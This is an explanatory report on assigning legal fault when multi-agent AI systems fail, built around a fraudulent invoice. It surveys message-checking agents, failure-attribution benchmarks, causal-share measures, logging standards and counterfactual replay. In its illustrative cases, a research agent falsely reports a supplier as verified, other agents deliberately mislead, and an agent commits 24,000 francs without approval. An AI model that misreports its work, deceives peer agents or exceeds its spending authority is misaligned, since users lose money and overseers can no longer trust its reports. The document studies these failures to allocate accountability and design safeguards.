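| Some messages false, no checks | 30.31 |
| Some messages false, with checks | 51.27 |

When false messages went unchecked, cars that cooperated did slightly worse than cars driving alone. To prevent this, three agents checked each message. One looked for harmful content, another compared the message with what the receiving car could see, and the third compared it with other cars' messages and the sender's earlier ones. The system averaged the agents' scores and ignored senders that looked too suspicious.

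The checks recovered most of the lost performance but still made many errors. When false messages also came from invented cars, the system scored 67% on F1, a measure that falls when the system misses bad senders or flags good ones. Scores varied widely by model, from 14% for GPT-4.1-mini to nearly 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Old messages that arrived late or for a second time were much harder to detect, with a score of 33%, perhaps because they had once been true.

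Speed is a bigger obstacle. The checks took 0.7 to 3.1 seconds, while real-time driving requires an answer within 20 to 500 milliseconds. The simulation paused until every model had replied, so the delay did not lower the driving scores. On a real road, a car moving at 50 km/h would travel 10 to 43 metres before the check finished.

A carmaker could not reasonably rely on checks this slow to decide whether to brake in an emergency. The checks could still help with less urgent decisions, such as whether to take another route after a car reports a closed road ahead.

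### What checking to expect now

Companies can reasonably leave routine checks to today's agents if the agents have a reliable record to compare reports against. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, supervising models rarely repeated a false fact when they had such a record. But a company should not treat a model's opinion that a report looks right, or agreement among several models, as a sufficient check on a large payment.

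A careful buyer would have its purchasing agent look up the supplier and record the result before reading the research agent's report. If the two conflict, the agent should hold the payment and ask a person. The results for Gemini 3 Flash suggest that telling an agent to think for itself is not enough, so the buyer also needs payment limits that the agent cannot override.

Someone should also test the agent with false reports before it handles real money. The tests should include a mistake by a source with a good record and cases where every source is wrong. Chen's method needs only ordinary access to a model and modest computing power, so a company that sells purchasing agents could not easily justify skipping these tests because of cost. A small business that buys an agent could fairly rely on the seller's results if it follows the seller's instructions.

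An agent that rejects all 100 fake suppliers in a test could still accept up to about 3% of similar fakes (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That risk may be acceptable for a £2,000 invoice but not for one of £200,000. The seller should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, and should include deliberate attempts to deceive the agent, since some agents will try to mislead others.

Whoever runs the reporting agent should make its work easier to check. Marchal and colleagues argue that trustworthy agents need proven competence, claims that others can test, and systems that record where information came from. A signed extract from the company register would help others test a claim and trace its source.

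Researchers have shown repeatedly in these experiments that language models follow wrong answers from their peers. A research company can therefore no longer plausibly claim that it did not foresee another agent accepting its confident but false answer. A buyer that let a language model approve a large payment with no other check has the same difficulty.

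## Whether the agent at fault can be identified afterwards

The buyer and the research company can each point to a mistake by the other's agent. To divide the loss by fault, a court needs to know which mistakes the agents made and whether those mistakes caused the loss. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the step that caused a multi-agent system to fail. If nobody can do this reliably, rules that don't require it, such as a presumption against the orchestrator's developer, become more attractive.

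### How often current methods find the right step

In May 2025, researchers released Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts read each log and agreed on which agent and which step were responsible for the failure, and language models then tried to identify the same agent and step. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

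Three methods from the autumn of 2026 do better. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list suspicious steps and graph how each step depended on earlier ones. The model picks one of the suspicious steps, follows its links in both directions, and estimates how much correcting each step would have improved the result.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that traces the information in a failed answer backwards. A model marks where errors entered, spread or disappeared, and separately checks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves up to four possible sources of the failure, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed.

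*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a model to classify whether the receiving agent in each important handoff used its source faithfully, passed on an existing error or introduced a new one. In one example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces furthest apart, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the wrong answer back to the program would not reveal that the next agent had made the mistake.

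Who&When has 126 logs averaging about nine steps from teams that software assembled, and 58 logs averaging about 52 steps from a hand-built team. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each group.

| Method | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, best of six models | – | 53.2 | – | 24.1 |
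| Liao and colleagues | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 31.0 |

The three methods' figures are not directly comparable, because only Wang and colleagues gave their method the correct answer to each task and because the methods used different language models. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, and three newer models did worse, so a newer model does not guarantee a better diagnosis.

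In long logs, even the best of these methods picks the wrong step about two times in three. Identifying the agent is easier, but a score of 74% is an average over other systems and tasks, not the probability that a company named by the software is at fault. In a dispute between only two agents, a random guess would be right half the time. Wang and colleagues warn against using their method to automate judgement or accountability. An expert witness could reasonably use such software to decide which part of a log to read first.

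### Doubts about the answer key

These scores are calculated as if each failure had one correct explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who marked every faulty step in 289 logs differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another might accept their starting with code. The paper argues that several explanations can be valid at once, and it ranks steps by how many experts marked them.

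In the invoice case, two experts could agree on every event in the log and still disagree about whether the purchasing agent should have phoned the supplier. A court, not the software, would have to settle that, because it depends on what reasonable care requires.

Researchers built *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failed runs, so that identifying the agent at fault would not depend on opinion. They replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserted an error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that the error caused to fail.

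However, inserted errors can be too easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied 311 runs with inserted errors from an agent that plays a text game. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning would be right 99.7% of the time, without reading any of it. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no such training, scored 56% to 59%.

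On another benchmark, a simple program that looked only at the words of the current step found 65.7% of inserted errors but 20.0% of natural ones, which the agents made by themselves. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. People will sue over natural errors, so a court should ask how well an attribution tool finds those.

Attribution is more reliable when the investigator can test the facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, an AI agent that investigates failures in software engineering by running code and tests. Its agreement with human judges was 0.833, compared with 0.929 among the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The facts in an invoice dispute can also be tested, because anyone can check whether the supplier was on the company register that day. This should make it easy to show that "supplier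 verified" was false, but it is harder to show why the research agent wrote it and whether the purchasing agent would have paid anyway.

### Definitions that favour one side

The two main definitions of the responsible step can lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts. Who&When defines it as the earliest error whose correction would have saved the task, assuming the earlier steps stayed the same and the later ones adapted to the correction. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026), which presents a benchmark of 220 failures, defines it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable.

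Suppose the invoice case goes like this:

1. The buyer tells its purchasing agent to pay an invoice, but to look up any new supplier on the company register first.
2. The purchasing agent asks the research agent whether the supplier is genuine.
3. The research agent replies "supplier verified" without opening the register.
4. The purchasing agent skips its own look-up.
5. The purchasing agent pays, and the money is gone.

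Correcting step 3 would have saved the money, because the research agent would have reported that no such company existed. Correcting step 4 would also have saved it, but step 3 came earlier, so the research agent is responsible under the Who&When definition.

After step 3, though, the purchasing agent could still have discovered the truth. The loss became inevitable only when it went ahead without the look-up, so under Chen and colleagues' definition the purchasing agent is responsible. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to catch such errors, misses it two steps later, and they attribute the failure to the second agent.

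The definitions conflict only when a later agent could still have caught the error, as the following variations show.

| What happened | Earliest correctable error | Point where failure became inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent skipped a check it had to make | False report | Skipped check |
| The purchasing agent had no way to check a false report | False report | False report |
| An orchestrator deleted a warning, and nobody later could recover it | Deletion | Deletion |
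| The purchasing agent misread an accurate report and paid at once | Misreading | Misreading |

A developer who wants to repair the system can use either definition, since both identify something worth fixing. In a lawsuit, the choice could decide who pays. A research company would prefer an expert who uses Chen and colleagues' definition, and a buyer one who uses the older definition.

Chen and colleagues' approach also depends on whose job it was to check. If the buyer had never told its agent to look suppliers up, the case for placing the failure at step 4 would be much weaker. A careless buyer that gave no such instruction would then be less likely to be blamed than a careful buyer whose agent disobeyed one. A court can avoid this by asking what a careful buyer would have told its agent to do.

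Other methods contain similar choices. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs its model to leave out agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions contributed to the failure. A purchasing agent that sends the money has surely contributed. Guo and colleagues count "unverified adoption" of information as a possible new error by the receiver, although they still end by looking for the earliest decisive error. When either of two corrections would have worked, Liao and colleagues use what they call responsibility-boundary principles, which separate the step that introduced an error from steps that only carried it out or passed it on.

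Wang and colleagues also cover failures that no single correction would have prevented, by choosing the step whose correction would have helped most. In one of their cases, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions for a puzzle, an orchestrator passed them on without checking, and a third agent made up an answer from them. Their method picked the third agent. This is sensible because an agent that receives an incomplete report can still say that it doesn't know. But the first two agents also contributed to the failure, and their share is left out when only one step can be named.

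### Measuring shared causation

Philosophers and economists have developed measures that do not require a single culprit. In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one alone. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote could change the result, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

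In the invoice case, avoiding either the false report or the missed check would have prevented the buyer's loss. The loss therefore depended fully on each mistake, so both have a degree of 1. The degrees measure only this dependence and are not shares of a total.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, produces shares that add up to one. For a loss, it is calculated by going through every order in which the mistakes could happen one at a time, assigning the whole loss in each order to the mistake that completes it, and averaging the results. With one false report and one missed check, there are two orders. The second mistake completes the loss in both, so each mistake gets half.

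Suppose two research agents, A and B, independently reported that the supplier was genuine, and either report alone would have been enough for the purchasing agent to pay. The loss would not have happened without both the missed check and at least one false report.

| Imagined order | Mistake that completes the loss |
|---|---|
| A's report, B's report, missed check | Missed check |
| B's report, A's report, missed check | Missed check |
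| A's report, missed check, B's report | Missed check |
| B's report, missed check, A's report | Missed check |
| Missed check, A's report, B's report | A's report |
| Missed check, B's report, A's report | B's report |

The two reports and the missed check can be put in six orders. The missed check completes the conditions for the loss in four of them, so its share is 2/3, and each report's share is 1/6. On a loss of £200,000, that is about £133,333 for the missed check and £33,333 for each report. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the missed check a degree of responsibility of 1 and each report 1/2, because either report would have been decisive only if the other had been different.

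The result depends on what counts as a separate mistake. Suppose one company runs both research agents. Its two reports have a combined share of 1/3 if they are counted separately, but the company's share rises to 1/2 if it is treated as a single participant. If B only repeated what A said, correcting A's report would have corrected B's as well, so A's report and the missed check get half each and B's repetition gets nothing. An investigator therefore has to find out where each report came from before calculating the shares.

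### Why a causal share is not yet blame

The buyer's causal share can rise even as its failure to check becomes more reasonable. Suppose ten independent research agents instead of two had reported that the supplier was genuine, and any one report would have been enough. The missed check's Shapley share would rise to 10/11, because the missed check would complete the loss in every order except those where it came first. Yet a buyer who has heard the same thing from ten independent sources has a much better excuse for not checking than a buyer who has heard it from one.

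The measures also treat careful and careless mistakes alike. The research agent might have searched the register properly and found a false entry that a fraudster had filed. Its report would still be one of two necessary causes, with a share of one half, even though the research company would have done nothing wrong.

Even the list of causes depends on a judgement about duties. The buyer's bank did not telephone the supplier either, and a call would have prevented the payment. If the calculation included the bank's missed call along with the false report and the buyer's missed check, each would get 1/3. Most people would leave the bank out because nobody expected it to call. But that choice depends on a view about who ought to have checked, which is what the parties are arguing about.

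Chockler and Halpern distinguished blame from responsibility. They defined a person's degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility across the situations that the person thought possible before acting. In the earlier example, a supplier that a research agent had cleared still had about a 0.2% chance of being fake. If a phone call would certainly have exposed a fake, a buyer who skipped the call would have a degree of blame of about 0.002. If the invoice named a bank account in an unexpected country, and this raised the chance of a fake to 30%, the buyer's degree of blame would be 0.3.

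This is closer to the legal idea of carelessness, though a court would use the beliefs a careful buyer should have had, not the ones this buyer had. It still leaves out the cost of the call and the size of the payment, both of which matter under Learned Hand's formula. Courts that assign percentages of fault weigh all of these factors, and the Shapley value could at most give them a starting point.

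### What each handoff should record

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of each handoff showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. The instructions are easy to overlook because many logs keep only what agents wrote.

Chen and colleagues measured how missing information affects attribution. With complete logs and the correct answer to the task, their main method identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Its accuracy on steps fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, to 23% without the description of the system and its agents, and to 17% without either. The logs in Who&When contain only outputs, and Chen and colleagues judged that this made at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably.

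In the invoice case, the inputs would show whether the research agent's warning about bank details reached the purchasing agent and how the orchestrator labelled the report. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that presented a model's own wrong statements, with the wording unchanged, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. This raised the rate at which models openly corrected the statements by 23 to 93 percentage points. An orchestrator that pastes a research agent's report into the purchasing agent's own notes could therefore make the purchasing agent less likely to question it.

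A useful record for the invoice would contain the following:

| Record | What it would help settle |
|---|---|
| The question, its purpose and the sum at stake | Whether the research company knew how the buyer would use the answer |
| Each search of the register and its result | Whether the research agent looked, and what it found |
| The report as sent and as received | Whether an orchestrator changed it |
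| Everything the purchasing agent could see when it paid | Whether it had a warning sign |
| The time of each step | Whether the report was out of date |
| Model versions, settings and instructions | Whether an expert can repeat the run |
| Human approvals and payment limits | Whether a person accepted the risk |

Digital signatures would make the record harder to dispute. If the research agent signs its report, the research company cannot easily deny sending it, and the buyer cannot alter it unnoticed. The purchasing agent could sign a receipt, so the buyer could not deny receiving the warning. An orchestrator should forward the signed original along with its own summary, because the research agent's signature does not cover the summary. As with messages between cars, a signature does not show that a report is true.

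A signature is also of little use if nobody knows who owns the key. Srinivasan argues that nobody can identify the responsible company, even from perfect logs, unless each agent has a verifiable identity tied to its developer. As with reputation records, the identity should also name the operator.

Some of the technical groundwork existed by June 2026, when Srinivasan reviewed it. NIST, the US standards agency, had announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February and made agent identity and authentication a research priority. Its concept paper covers how existing identity standards could work for agents. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for monitoring software, had published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decisions. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol already defined how agents communicate with each other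 and with tools, and a W3C web standards group was working on identity and discovery. Srinivasan complained that no law required companies to combine and use these.

### Yao's standard and missing logs

Yao would make the log the main evidence in court, because it is much easier to examine than the inside of a language model or a user's unspoken intentions. For each harmful step, a court would ask four questions:

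1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected a third party, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

Yao applies this to a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was connected to his goal, but he had never approved sponsorship as a way to reach it. In Yao's view, the developer or operator may be liable if it let the agent commit that much money without a spending cap or confirmation. If the man had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make payments, he could be partly at fault.

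If an agent paid a £200,000 invoice, the first two questions would be easy to answer. The buyer wanted to pay its suppliers, and the log links that goal to the payment. The dispute would be about whether the agent had permission to pay that much and whether anyone confirmed the payment.

Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers addresses the same concerns. Before taking a high-risk action, the agent must describe it and get a clear yes. A user can relax this requirement, but a general permission to act alone does not cover every serious step. During a long task, the agent must also periodically confirm that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or operator that controls the recording must keep the prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions in logs that reveal tampering.

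This standard is much easier to apply than a general test of whether the agent behaved reasonably, because a judge can check whether a product has a confirmation screen without understanding how a language model works. But a confirmation screen does not prove care. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirming everything, and that nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions or ordinary users' behaviour.

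The company most likely to be sued often controls the log. Yao would therefore let courts treat missing or selective records as evidence of a defective design, infer that the missing records would have hurt the company that should have kept them, or make that company prove its case. Under a similar EU rule, a court presumes a defect if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

Yao developed the framework for one person working with one AI system and expects the evidence to become more complicated when agents delegate to each other. When two companies run the agents, each controls half of the record. The research company should bear the consequences if nobody can tell whether its agent opened the register, and the company hosting the purchasing agent should bear them if nobody can tell what that agent saw. A small buyer that rents its agent usually cannot decide what the software records,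 so it would be unfair to hold a missing record against the buyer.

### When the log is not enough

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a finished transcript cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. They cite a study of 150 logs in which missing or faulty verification was also common in successful runs. So even a complete log showing that a purchasing agent skipped a check does not prove that the check would have changed the outcome.

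Guo and colleagues' results illustrate how weak such evidence can be. In the Who&When logs, 11.9% of the decisions their method flagged as introducing an error were the decisive step, compared with 5.2% of the decisions it did not flag.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to restore the system to the moment before the purchasing agent read the false report, replace only that report with an accurate one, and let the agent continue. If the agent then stops the payment, the false report mattered. Investigators have to go back to a point before the payment, because changing the report afterwards, while the money is still missing, would create a situation that could never have occurred.

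Restoring the moment exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and compared each restored copy with the original run. The copies diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files were identical, and copies of the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing the copies would not have revealed the problem. The copies diverged because the files left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and every copy matched the original once that was saved too.

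The experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model, and the differences never changed the final result of the task. It therefore shows that a convincing replay can be wrong, but not how often this would mislead a court. An expert who replays a disputed run should at least show that the unedited version reproduces what originally happened.

A language model that another company hosts can give different answers to the same input, so an exact match may be impossible. The expert would then have to run the model many times with each version of the report and compare the results. The supplier's website and the register may also have changed since the payment, so the replay needs the saved responses. If the provider has withdrawn the model, nobody can run the test. A buyer that depends on an agent for large payments would be wise to have a contract that requires the provider to keep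 the old version available for as long as someone could still sue.
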